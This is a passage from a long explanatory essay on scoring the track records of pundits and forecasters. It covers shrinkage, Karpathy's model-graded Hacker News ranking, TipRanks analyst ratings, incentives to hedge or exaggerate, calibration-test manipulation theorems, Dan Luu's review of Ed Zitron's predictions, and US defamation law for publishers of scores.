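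Aldous simulated a larger tournament, with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. But the winner of the tournament was most often around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones scatter around the true probabilities, and with so many of them, a few will err, by chance, toward what happens. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 points, the winners came from nearer the top, though still not reliably from the top few.

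The simulation probably overstates the problem for pundits because, as Aldous admits, it treats each person's errors as independent. Real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes, so their errors are likely to differ less. Still, a publisher has no good reason to call the top-ranked person the best forecaster.

Shrinkage reduces the influence of luck by moving each score towards the group's average, and it moves short records furthest. A simple version is

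adjusted score = (correct claims + *k* × group average) ÷ (claims + *k*).

Shrinking scores toward the average is like adding *k* average claims to everyone's record. The right *k* depends on how much people's real accuracy differs. If the average is 50% and real accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, *k* should be about 40. Someone with 8 correct claims out of 10 then goes from 80% to 56%, and someone with 70 out of 100 goes from 70% to 64%. The longer record now ranks higher, as it should, because ten claims are weak evidence of unusual skill.

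Shrinkage makes a brilliant newcomer look ordinary until their record grows. It also can't correct for a biased selection of claims or a judge's errors, and it will shrink scores too little if the publisher counts five versions of one opinion as five claims.

### The Hacker News grades

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, built a ranking that shows many of these problems. He had noticed that a language model was good at comparing old online discussions with what happened later. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy describes using a model this way on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. His software took the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015 and sent each one, with its comments, to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

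The prompt was to write a summary and an account of what happened later, and to give awards for the most prescient and most wrong comments. The next instruction was to "Give out grades to specific people for their comments, considering what happened." The prompt had no definition of a prediction and no instruction to leave out people who had made none. The software averaged each person's grades, and Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks 1,505 accounts by that average.

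Several of the people it graded objected in the discussion on Hacker News. The user tptacek, who came second, wrote that the model "appears to be rating threads and not individual comments." One of his A+ grades was for a discussion in which he had written only one comment, about a sentence long. Another user, kbenson, was surprised to be on the list after avoiding predictions for years. A third, Natsu, had received an A for mentioning that he had never seen a certain fault in a computer game.

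Other readers found more examples. The fourth-placed user had received an A for accurately describing American bombing in the Second World War. The user slg had received a B− partly for underestimating how long a website's business model would last, but his comment said only that he disliked the site. Karpathy agreed that the model was "a little too willing to give out grades" for comments that were good or bad in a general sense. He had also noticed that the model recognised some usernames, which seemed to affect its grades. One reader suggested replacing the names at random to measure the effect.

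Grading people who made no prediction changed the order of the ranking. The account in 14th place got a C for submitting an article, with a note that it had made no visible prediction. Removing that grade would raise its average from 3.59 to 3.69 and move it to third place if nothing else changed.

The ranking appears to use shrinkage. The account in last place had one D and three Fs, which average 0.25, but the page shows 1.46. Adding three grades of 3.07, roughly a B, to the account's own four gives 1.46, and the same formula reproduces the averages near the top. A reader took the 1.46 for a mistake. Karpathy calls the average an "imdb-style score", after the film website IMDb, whose list of top films uses a similar adjustment.

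Without the adjustment, the sixth-placed account would have ranked above the first-placed one, since it averaged 4.20 from three grades and the first-placed account averaged 3.92 from 25. But the adjustment adds only three extra grades, which is not many. Two of the sixth-placed account's own grades were for comments made on the same day about the messaging service Telegram. Counting those two as one would lower its score from 3.63 to 3.50 and drop it out of the top 17.

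Readers also complained that the grades ignored difficulty. One said anyone can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow, and others wanted to give more credit to people who had been right when most of the discussion was against them. The user mcmoor suggested estimating which way the discussion leaned by comparing the total votes for comments on each side of a claim. That would be a crude benchmark, since people also vote for comments that are funny or well written, but the votes would date from around the time of the prediction.

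### Stock analysts

Scoring people against share prices avoids most disputes about what happened. TipRanks, a company that rates financial experts, does this for analysts, bloggers, fund managers and company insiders. According to TipRanks' *Frequently Asked Questions*, its software finds recommendations published online and has records going back to January 2009. A "buy" counts as a success if the share makes money over the next year, or until the analyst changes the recommendation. A "sell" counts as a bet that the price will fall.

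TipRanks gives experts up to five stars based on the share of their recommendations that made money, their average return, and the number of recommendations. The average return matters more than the success rate. TipRanks explains that someone with a 1,000% return on a single recommendation would rank very low, while someone who averaged 2% over hundreds of them would rank very high. This protects readers against short lucky records, much as shrinkage does. But 2% over a year is less than American shares usually gain, so the second expert may have had no skill either.

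By default, TipRanks does not compare recommendations with a benchmark. If an analyst recommends a technology share at $20 and it rises to $25, the site records a gain of 25%. Users can choose to compare the share with a fund that tracks the whole sector. If that fund rose from $20 to $30 over the same period, the recommendation counts as a loss. With a benchmark, a recommended share that drops 20% can also count as a success if the benchmark drops further.

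Without a benchmark, analysts who cover a booming industry will tend to rise in the ranking together. TipRanks (2022) reported that analysts of basic materials and financial companies dominated its list of the 25 best in 2021, a change from before. A good year for those industries is at least as likely an explanation as unusual skill among the analysts.

Success rates and average returns can also give very different impressions of the same person. TipRanks cites Ming-Hsun Lee of Bank of America Securities, a five-star analyst whose recommendations succeeded only 45% of the time but returned 90.9% on average. An investor would reasonably prefer this to being right often and earning little. But the average covers only 22 recommendations, and a single share that rose to 21 times its price would produce it even if the other 21 made nothing overall. An average is very sensitive to lucky hits,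 although TipRanks claims that using it rules them out. The success rate is the part of the formula that guards against them.

Academic researchers have tested whether a high ranking predicts later results, in a study summarised by Alpha Architect, an American investment firm. They looked at analysts who appeared in four "star" rankings, including those of *Institutional Investor* magazine and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the year after their selection, the stars' "buy" recommendations did better than other analysts', but their "sell" recommendations did not. The "buy" result is some evidence that the rankings measure skill, since luck alone wouldn't carry over to the following year. But a single star rating would mislead an investor who wanted to know what to sell.

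Even when nobody disputes the price, a publisher has to choose the period, the benchmark and how to weigh frequent small gains against rare large ones. An analyst's recommendations are also far from independent, because shares in one industry tend to move together. CXO Advisory had fewer of these choices to make because the 6,600 forecasts it graded all concerned the American market as a whole.

### One overall score or several

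An overall score is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on what a person talks about. Suppose Carol makes mostly factual claims and David makes mostly predictions.

| | Factual claims right | Predictions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% |
| David | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59% |

David is more accurate than Carol on both kinds of claim but finishes 21 points behind her, because predictions are harder and he makes more of them. Giving the two kinds equal weight would put David ahead, by 72.5% to 65%. The publisher would then have to defend the equal weights. Carol's record on elections also still wouldn't help a reader decide whether to trust her figures.

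Separate scores for factual claims, predictions and promises avoid this problem, which is a good reason to follow Forethought's design. Scores by subject are useful too, since someone can be excellent on monetary policy and very poor on war. TipRanks advises people who want to invest in a particular sector to look for that sector's highest-ranked analysts.

But each division leaves fewer claims per score. For someone who is right 60% of the time, 200 independent claims give a margin of error of about 7 points. Splitting them evenly into five subjects raises it to about 15 points, and splitting each subject evenly into three kinds of claim raises it to about 26. With 15 scores per person, a few will look remarkably good or bad by chance, and journalists and rivals will quote those.

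The publisher can also use shrinkage here, moving a subject score towards the same person's score for that kind of claim across all subjects, rather than towards the average of all speakers. Suppose someone is right on 55% of all their predictions and on 9 out of 12 about the economy. Adding 40 hypothetical predictions, 55% of them right, lowers the economics score from 75% to about 60%. The adjusted score still suggests some strength in economics, but gives less weight to a record of only 12 claims.

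For most public figures, the best compromise is probably one score for each kind of claim, with scores by subject only where the record is long enough. Each score should come with its margin of error and the number of separate opinions it is based on. Where the margins overlap heavily, the publisher can list people in broad groups instead of ranking them individually.

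## How people change what they say when they are scored

Commentators who know someone is grading them may check their facts more carefully and think harder before they predict. Or they may stay as accurate as before and change only the wording, number or subject of their claims. The table lists the main ways they can try to raise their scores without knowing more.

| Response | Example | Effect on a simple hit rate |
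|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | "The bank will come under pressure", not "the bank will fail by June" | Turns a miss into an ambiguous verdict |
| No deadline | "The bubble will burst" | Nobody can ever mark the claim wrong |
| Near-certain claims | "Share prices will go up and down this year" | Adds easy hits |
| Silence on hard questions | Declining to forecast a close election | Removes likely misses |
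| Deletion | Taking down a post that has aged badly | Hides a miss, unless someone kept a copy |
| Copying the consensus | Repeating the market's forecast | Brings the score close to the market's |
| One extreme bet | Predicting a crash this year | Usually adds a miss, occasionally brings fame |

A published score gives people a reason to stay silent or repeat the consensus more often than they otherwise would. Neither behavior proves bad faith. An analyst with no view on a close election ought to stay silent, and repeating the consensus is sensible for anyone without special knowledge.

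### The gain from hedging

Suppose a speaker makes 100 predictions and gets 60 right. If half of the 40 misses are so vague that the judge calls them ambiguous, and the publisher leaves ambiguous claims out of the score, the speaker gets 60 out of 80, or 75%. Without hedging, the speaker would have needed 15 more correct predictions to reach 75%.

Speakers don't know in advance which predictions will fail, so they can't hedge only the misses. Suppose a speaker makes 100 predictions, gets 60 right, and words half of the hits and half of the misses vaguely. If the judge excludes all 50 vague predictions as ambiguous, 30 hits and 20 misses remain, and the score is still 60%. The speaker gains only if the judge treats vague hits and vague misses differently, which a judge can easily do. "The bank will come under pressure" looks right if the bank fails and unclear if it doesn't. If the judge counts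 the vague hits but excludes the vague misses, the speaker has 60 hits and 20 misses, and the score rises to 75%.

A publisher can prevent this by requiring the judge to write down, before the outcome is known, what would make the claim wrong. If nothing would, the judge can't count the claim as right either.

Under this rule, people can still be vague about their weakest subjects. That raises their score even if the judge is even-handed, as it did for Anna in the earlier comparison with Ben. The publisher could instead infer probabilities from the vague wording, but that has the difficulties described earlier.

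### What a proper scoring rule does and doesn't protect

Under the Brier score, a proper scoring rule in which lower is better, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 from saying 60%, 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.40 from saying 100%. The forecaster therefore does best by stating their true belief. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score by 0.16, but retreating to 50% worsens it by only 0.01, so the rule discourages exaggeration much more than excessive caution in this case. The forecaster would need about 370 independent forecasts before the advantage of saying 60% over 50% exceeded its margin of error.

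The Brier score gives people a reason to state their real beliefs, but it also gives them a reason to avoid hard questions. Someone who speaks only when 95% sure can expect a score of about 0.05, where lower is better, while someone who gives an honest 60% on a hard question can expect about 0.24.

### Why reputation favours the consensus

Many forecasters care less about a scoring formula than about whether their audience thinks they are well informed. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this motive in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

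Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates at 90% of meetings like the next one. Half of all analysts have evidence that is always right, and the other half have evidence no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the analysts, knows who is in which half, so any one analyst's evidence has a 75% chance of being right.

One analyst's evidence points to no cut. Out of 1,000 such meetings, 100 would end without a cut, and the evidence would correctly point to no cut in 75 of them. The other 900 would end with a cut, and the evidence would wrongly point to no cut in 225 of them. The evidence would therefore point to no cut in 300 meetings, of which 75 would end without one, so the analyst should put the chance of no cut at 25%.

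If the audience assumes that analysts report what their evidence shows, a correct call raises its estimate of the chance that the analyst is well informed from 50% to 67%. A wrong call lowers the estimate to zero, because well-informed analysts never err. "No cut" has a 25% chance of being right, so saying it gives the analyst an expected reputation of 25% × 67%, or 17%. "Cut" has a 75% chance, which gives 75% × 67%, or 50%. The analyst therefore says "cut" and keeps the contrary evidence private. Others in the same position do the same, and the audience hears a unanimous forecast that includes none of their private evidence.

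Ottaviani and Sørensen found that once audiences learn to expect a bias towards the consensus, forecasts lose that bias but become imprecise, because forecasters can credibly convey only the rough direction of what they know. Forecasters can therefore be vague even when they aren't trying to avoid a bad grade.

A Brier score would give the analyst a reason to say "75% chance of a cut" while colleagues with the opposite evidence say 96%. This works only if the analyst cares more about the score than about looking like an expert when the decision is announced.

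### Why contests reward exaggeration

Rankings give forecasters a different reason to misstate their beliefs. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters competing over a single event. One believes it is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen. By saying 95% instead, the first would win if the event happens, which by their own estimate raises their chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

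The exaggeration worsens the first forecaster's expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.16 to about 0.18, and quadruples the chance of winning. The Brier score is still a proper rule, but the forecaster now cares only about beating the rival's score. Witkowski and colleagues summarise earlier work by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which found that people who care about their rank will typically want to state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

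Competitors have done this in practice. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The organisers had asked for probabilities, but Landgraf told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the probabilities that gave him the best chance of finishing in the top five.

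The temptation also depends on a forecaster's rank. Someone far behind has little to lose from a long shot. A leader can stay ahead by copying the runner-up's remaining forecasts, because identical forecasts get identical scores.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule for picking a single winner without using chance can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only as many possible results as there are forecasters, but a forecaster can state any probability between 0 and 1, so some dishonest changes to a forecast won't affect who wins. They propose a lottery instead. With two forecasters, each starts with an even chance of the prize, and the one who scores better on the event gets a somewhat larger chance. In the example, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time by saying 80% and 49.4% by saying 95%.

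Choosing the winner by a lottery weighted by accuracy restores the incentive for honesty, but it makes the result of a single event almost random. If a lottery is held for each of many independent events and the prize goes to whoever wins the most, the most accurate forecaster almost always gets it. But few readers would accept a ranking of politicians decided partly by chance. A publisher can instead reduce the temptation to gamble by not naming a winner, although any cut-off for a top group brings some of it back. The Good Judgment Project gave "superforecaster" status and a paid trip to a conference to the top 2% of its participants, so those just below the cut-off had a reason to gamble.

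Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the simple average of honest ones, though there are better ways to combine honest forecasts. But averaging doesn't help someone who is deciding whether to believe a single commentator.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

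A publisher might certify people as well calibrated instead of ranking them. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing can earn such a certificate. Olszewski and Sandroni explain in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) that the forecaster can do this with only a random device, such as a coin, whatever sequence of events occurs.

The forecaster bases each forecast on their own past errors instead of the weather. Suppose it rained on five of the ten days when the forecast was 40%, one more than the forecast implied. It rained on four of the ten days when the forecast was 50%, one fewer than implied. The forecaster then tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow.

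| | Forecaster says 40% | Forecaster says 50% | Average change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Error grows by 0.6 of a day | Error shrinks by 0.5 | +0.05 |
| No rain | Error shrinks by 0.4 | Error grows by 0.5 | +0.05 |

Whatever the weather, the total error grows very slowly on average, and even more slowly with steps finer than ten percentage points. The coin is essential because, if the forecaster followed a predictable rule, it could rain whenever the forecast was low and be sunny whenever it was high.

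Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes far beyond calibration. As *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarises the result, any test that a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass can also be passed by an ignorant one, whatever happens. The reasoning treats the test as a game:

1. The tester wants a test that someone who knows the true probabilities will pass, say, 95% of the time.
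2. Imagine that an opponent chooses the process that generates the events. If the opponent reveals the process first, the forecaster can repeat it and pass 95% of the time.
3. A standard theorem about two-player games, the minimax theorem, implies that the forecaster can do equally well by going first, provided that they choose at random among many possible forecasts.

The forecaster in step 3 knows nothing about the process but still passes 95% of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no fixed end date. Eran Shmaya extended it to every test that, like a track record, uses only the events and the forecasts the expert actually made.

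Threatening to punish failure does little to deter ignorant experts. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who pays experts for their forecasts but fines them more than that payment if they fail the test. An ignorant expert who is nearly certain to pass can accept this deal with little risk. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), which studies contracts instead of tests, notes that simple contracts tied to outcomes have a related weakness.

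Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that ignorant experts can't be sure of passing. But it requires an expert to give a probability for the next event after every possible history, including histories that never occur, and podcast guests won't do that. Another solution is to assume that events follow a restricted pattern, such as one where their order doesn't affect their probability. This assumption suits repeated tosses of the same coin much better than politics.

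The theorems make assumptions that rarely hold for pundits. They assume that the forecaster states probabilities for a long series of events, knows the test in advance and cares only about passing. They also assume that the tester presumes nothing about how the events arise and gives only a pass or a fail. Most public figures make too few numerical forecasts to use the coin method, and nothing suggests that any of them use it. The results are still a good reason not to treat calibration alone as proof of knowledge.

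### Comparing experts with one another

In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that two experts gave to what actually happened. If one of them knows the true probabilities, the test can identify that expert within a fixed number of forecasts, unless the two experts' forecasts are nearly the same.

Suppose an informed forecaster gives 90% to one of two outcomes each day and is right on nine days out of ten, while an ignorant one says 50% every day. Multiplying the probabilities each gave to the actual outcomes yields about 0.039 (0.9⁹ × 0.1) for the informed forecaster and about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰) for the ignorant one. After only ten days, the evidence favours the informed forecaster by about 40 to 1. An ignorant forecaster can use the coin method to stay calibrated, but still won't know any more about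 what will happen tomorrow.

The guarantee holds only if one of the two experts is informed. If neither is, the test may still pick a winner, but only because that expert was luckier. Both must also forecast the same events without seeing each other's answers, or the ignorant one can copy the informed one. For public figures, a market price or crowd forecast would usually have to take the place of the second expert. Beating it over a long series of forecasts shows that a commentator has some knowledge, which good calibration alone may not show.

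### Warning letters to state legislators

The best-known field evidence that scrutiny can improve accuracy comes from *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Before the November 2012 elections, they randomly divided nearly 1,200 legislators in nine American states into three groups. One group received a series of letters warning of damage to their reputation and election prospects if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. The second received letters saying only that a study was monitoring the accuracy of campaign statements, and the third received nothing.

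Legislators who received the warnings were substantially less likely than the others to get a negative rating from PolitiFact or to have someone publicly question their accuracy. The groups were assigned at random, so differences between the legislators in them are unlikely to explain the result. Sending a few letters is also very cheap.

The result rests on few cases. In a group of 400, a rate of 2% or 3% means that only 8 to 12 legislators drew any such criticism, so a handful of decisions by fact-checkers could noticeably change the estimate. The outcome is also an indirect measure of honesty. Legislators can avoid negative ratings by checking their facts, but also by speaking less or saying nothing specific enough to check.

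The experiment also tested a warning rather than a published score, and it covered campaign statements, not forecasts. State legislators get little national attention, so a letter about fact-checkers may have been news to them. A television pundit who has been wrong in public for years may react less. Researchers could run a similar experiment on commentators by notifying a random selection of them that grading had begun. They would need to measure both how many precise claims the commentators made and how accurate those claims were, because a rise in accuracy would mean much less if the number of checkable claims fell by half.

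### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely quoted critics of the AI industry. His newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers, according to a Wired profile quoted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026). Dan Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in 2026 and found them generally wrong.

Some of Zitron's predictions were clear enough for anyone to check. He wrote in the summer of 2024 that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked," according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. He thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it. Luu reports that Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also thought the coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, and it sold for $60 billion,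 according to the part of Luu's list that Tsai reproduces.

Another of Zitron's predictions shows how hard it is to be fair to someone with a bad record. A Reddit user wrote that Zitron had wrongly predicted OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. But Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. It raised the money, so the prediction was right.

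Luu nonetheless left the prediction out of the scored list. OpenAI expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or close. Luu would have given the prediction a probability of at least 99.9%, so its coming true was not evidence of foresight.

Counting near-certain claims could also distort a score badly. Suppose someone gives 99% to ten bold predictions that all fail, for an average Brier score of 0.98. Adding 90 near-certainties that come true lowers the average to about 0.10, which would look excellent. But leaving claims out by hand gives the grader a lot of discretion, especially when the grader already knows the outcome and thinks little of the speaker. A safer method is to keep every claim and compare it with the probability informed observers would have given it. If they would have said 99.9%, the speaker gets 0.001 of a claim's credit for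 being right, and nobody has to decide whether the claim was a tautology.

Zitron once answered a question about when the AI bubble would pop with "No later than Q2 2026". In a passage that Luu quotes, Zitron stands by his prediction but writes that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he would rather describe what the bubble's popping would involve. Luu also found fewer dated statements and many more open-ended ones after that point, and wondered whether this was a reaction to earlier misses.

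Zitron (2025) gives a different reason in *AI Bubble 2027*. He says he hesitates to give direct timelines because the markets are irrational, and he expects a collapse to be a series of events that could take a year or more. He lists conditions instead, including slower growth at the chipmaker Nvidia and the failure of either OpenAI or Anthropic. This is reasonable, since economists have often been right about a bubble and wrong about when it would burst.

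However, a judge can mark an undated condition right when it occurs, but never wrong. The same article describes itself as an account of what could happen in the next 18 months, so a judge could use that as the deadline, although "could" makes even this hard to score. It also calls a rival forecast cowardly for using made-up company names instead of committing to a prediction.

Zitron does not appear to have replied to Luu's review. His record would look the same if he were avoiding bad grades, had concluded that nobody can time a crash, or had moved on to subjects with more distant outcomes. Luu's post can't have caused the change in Zitron's predictions, because the change came first. Luu also gives only an impression of the change, with no count. A better test would compare the share of Zitron's predictions that had dates before and after his clearest misses, and do the same for critics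 who had no such misses. This would show whether his behaviour changed, but not why.

The selection of predictions adds some uncertainty. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list that didn't favour right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the linked posts, and removed claims that seemed unfalsifiable or tautological. Luu expects the post to contain errors, and has already corrected one prediction that was probably about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. A reader quoted by Tsai thinks Zitron is broadly right that AI companies may never earn enough to cover their commitments and that overbuilding data centres could cause an economic crisis. Neither concern has a date, so the failed predictions don't refute them, but Zitron can't be given credit for them yet.

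People with bad records don't always change what they say. Luu compares Zitron to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. England still existed in 2000, but in 2015 Ehrlich said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Luu also quotes the writer Michał Zalewski, who thinks that strong, simple positions attract a following and balanced ones don't. If he is right, hedging may hurt a forecaster more than being wrong.

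### Testing the countermeasures

Forethought suggests making high trustworthiness a point of pride, with leaderboards that rank people on both their trustworthiness and how novel or interesting their claims are. The proposal hasn't been tested, but simple examples show where the main countermeasures would work and where people could get round them.

Archived copies are the most reliable. If the speaker with 60 hits and 40 misses deletes 20 of the misses, a collector who arrives later will calculate a score of 75%, while one who saved everything on the day it appeared will still get 60%. The archive also has to include paywalled material. Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* gives its detailed predictions after the paywall, so software that collects free pages would miss most of them.

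Penalties for deleting posts are hard to justify because some people automatically delete all their posts after a few months, and counting every deleted post as a miss would give them a score of zero. A publisher that archives posts can still score deleted claims, so it doesn't need a penalty. It can instead report the share of hits and misses that each person deletes. For example, someone might delete 20 of their 40 misses (50%) but only 3 of their 60 hits (5%). Automatic deletion would remove hits and misses at the same rate.

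If a publisher measures credit for informative claims against a benchmark, such as a prediction market's probability, people gain little by predicting near-certainties or copying others. Someone who repeats the market's probability gets the same score as the market. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely when the market's probability is 50% can expect to beat the market's Brier score by 0.04 by reporting that belief. If they believe it is 60% likely, the expected gain is 0.01.

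The publisher should add up these gains instead of averaging them. Suppose one person holds both of those beliefs, about two different events. Stating both instead of only the first lowers the average gain from 0.04 to 0.025 but raises the total from 0.04 to 0.05. Averaging therefore rewards the person for keeping quiet about the second belief. Totals favour people who talk a lot, so the publisher would have to count repeated versions of one opinion once. It would also need a benchmark for every claim, and often none is available.

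If a language model rated how interesting each claim is, no benchmark would be needed, but this could bring back the problem Forethought wants to solve. Provocative claims are often interesting, and people would soon learn which kinds the model rated highly.

Reporting the rate of unscorable statements makes hedging visible, but speakers can lower that rate by adding easy predictions. The speaker who hedged half the misses has a score of 75%, with 20 of 100 predictions unscorable. Adding 100 trivial predictions that all come true cuts the unscorable share to 10% and raises the score to 89%. A publisher therefore needs the benchmark as well, because each measure detects a tactic that the other misses.

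Keeping part of the test secret might also help. The result about ignorant forecasters assumes that they know the test, and Forethought suggests sometimes changing how AI systems are evaluated so that developers can't tailor their systems to the evaluation. A publisher of track records could announce its rules in advance but draw a random sample of claims after the year ends, then publish the sample so that outsiders can audit it. Speakers would know how vague predictions are scored, but not which of their remarks would be included.

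## Legal exposure of those who publish the scores

People who get a low score may sue the publisher. Forethought lists lawsuits among the main obstacles to its proposal and tentatively suggests that publishers protect themselves by describing the method in detail and making clear that the score is only the method's output. American court rulings support disclosing the method more than they support relying on the disclaimer. The closest rulings concern ratings of lawyers, software firms, hotels and news sites, and the labels that fact-checkers put on social media posts.

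### One published line under American law

Suppose a website says that the economist Ruth Hale was "right on 38% of predictions". Its software found 50 of her predictions with known outcomes and marked 19 right. To win a defamation case, Hale would have to show that the line states something false about her, that it damages her reputation, and that the publisher was at fault.

A publisher sued for defamation over a score would probably argue that the score is an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to give opinions a blanket exemption. A newspaper columnist had written that Michael Milkovich, a high school wrestling coach, lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The Court reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", because both imply that the speaker knows of facts behind the accusation. But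 it held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before a media publisher can be liable for it.

Hale's score of 38% is part fact and part judgment. Anyone can check whether the software marked 19 of 50 predictions right. If the page lists 25 marked right, the published score is false, and calling it an opinion won't protect the publisher. It is much harder to prove whether a loosely worded forecast deserved to be marked right. The phrase "38% of predictions" may also suggest all of Hale's predictions, when the software found only those she made on one podcast.

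Publishers are safer when they disclose the basis of an opinion, since readers can then look at the facts and disagree. But the Supreme Court has said that an opinion may still imply something false if the disclosed facts are incorrect or incomplete, or if the assessment of them is erroneous. A link from the 38% to all 50 verdicts therefore protects the publisher only if the linked quotations and outcomes are accurate.

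Fault is usually the hardest thing for a well-known person to prove. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967, and it requires clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Private individuals suing over a matter of public concern need only show some fault, such as carelessness, but must prove actual malice to get punitive damages. This difference matters for systems that grade everyone who speaks. A television economist is probably a public figure, but a one-time podcast guest may not be, and most of the Hacker News users in Andrej Karpathy's ranking are not. The Ohio courts decided that even Milkovich, a successful coach in a local controversy, was a private figure.

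A recent case shows how much the malice rule protects publishers. The Satanic Temple sued Newsweek over an article that included a quotation about covering up alleged sexual abuse. A federal appeals court ruled for Newsweek on 28 May 2026 because the Temple had no adequate evidence of actual malice, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Affirms Judgment For Newsweek In Defamation Suit Over Website Article* (2026). *The Satanic Temple v. Newsweek*, a summary by the law firm CDAS, explains that a publisher who doesn't doubt a statement has no duty to investigate it. The reporting failures the Temple complained of were at most negligent.

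Many states have laws against SLAPPs, strategic lawsuits meant to silence people through the cost of defending themselves. In California, a publisher can ask the court to strike the claim early. The publisher must first show that the suit arises from speech on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning. A publisher who gets the claim struck can recover legal fees.

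This protection became slightly weaker in October 2025. Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Eliminates Right of Immediate Appeal* (2025) explains that publishers in the federal courts of California and other western states can still file such motions, but if they lose, they can no longer appeal immediately and may have to go through the rest of the case first. Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* notes that three other federal appeals courts still allow immediate appeals. The publisher's legal costs can therefore depend on where Hale sues.

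### Lawyers, software firms and hotels

The closest case to a dispute over a computed score is *Browne v. Avvo Inc* (2007), which concerned a website that rated lawyers from 1 to 10. John Henry Browne, a Seattle lawyer with 35 years' experience, received 5.5. He and another lawyer sued under Washington's consumer protection law rather than for defamation, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that no reasonable reader would take the 5.5 as a fact about Browne. Avvo had chosen which attributes mattered and how much weight to give each, and someone else with the same data could have arrived at a very different rating.

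Avvo hadn't disclosed its weights, but it described its ratings as assessments and let readers see the underlying information. The plaintiffs pointed out that Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had a lower rating than Avvo's own chief executive. The judge was surprised by this but didn't consider it proof that either rating was false. He was openly scornful of lawyer ratings in general, which helped Avvo because a rating that nobody should take seriously is hard to call a false statement of fact.

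The legal scholar Goldman concludes in *Avvo Wins Big in Ratings Lawsuit* that ratings can be opinion even when an algorithm generates them. A later court followed the same reasoning when another lawyer sued Avvo. Goldman welcomes that result in *Avvo Defeats False Advertising Lawsuit Alleging Pay-to-Play* but adds that an algorithm might misprocess its data. In Hale's case, that could mean counting one failed prediction five times.

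The judge in Browne also treated errors in the lawyers' profiles separately from the ratings. The plaintiffs said some entries didn't match the bar association's records. He rejected this claim because the free profiles weren't "trade or commerce" under the consumer law and the alleged losses were too remote, without holding that a wrong disciplinary record is an opinion. He also mentioned an earlier case in which a newspaper's mortgage-rate table fell outside the law but might have been covered if lenders had paid to be listed. A track-record site that charges people for inclusion or a better profile could lose the same protection.

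Gartner, a research company, won a similar case over an even more subjective rating. It had placed the software firm ZL Technologies among the "Niche Players" on its "Magic Quadrant", a chart that scores companies on "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), the Ninth Circuit considered whether the general tone of the report suggested fact, whether the language was figurative, and whether the statement could be proved true or false. Almost all of the fifteen categories behind the chart were qualitative, only one directly concerned products, and nothing suggested that Gartner had tested any. Gartner also described the report's contents as opinions. The ruling is not binding precedent, but the court applied the same test as in the Avvo case.

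ZL objected that Gartner sold its reports as expert guidance and then called them mere opinion in court. Research Live's *ZL calls Gartner stance on libel suit ‘misleading’* quotes ZL as saying that businesses "expect better from Gartner". The objection failed, but it has some force against an automated track record, which appeals mainly because it checks claims against events. The more a publisher advertises its percentage as an objective measurement, the less it resembles Gartner's "vision".

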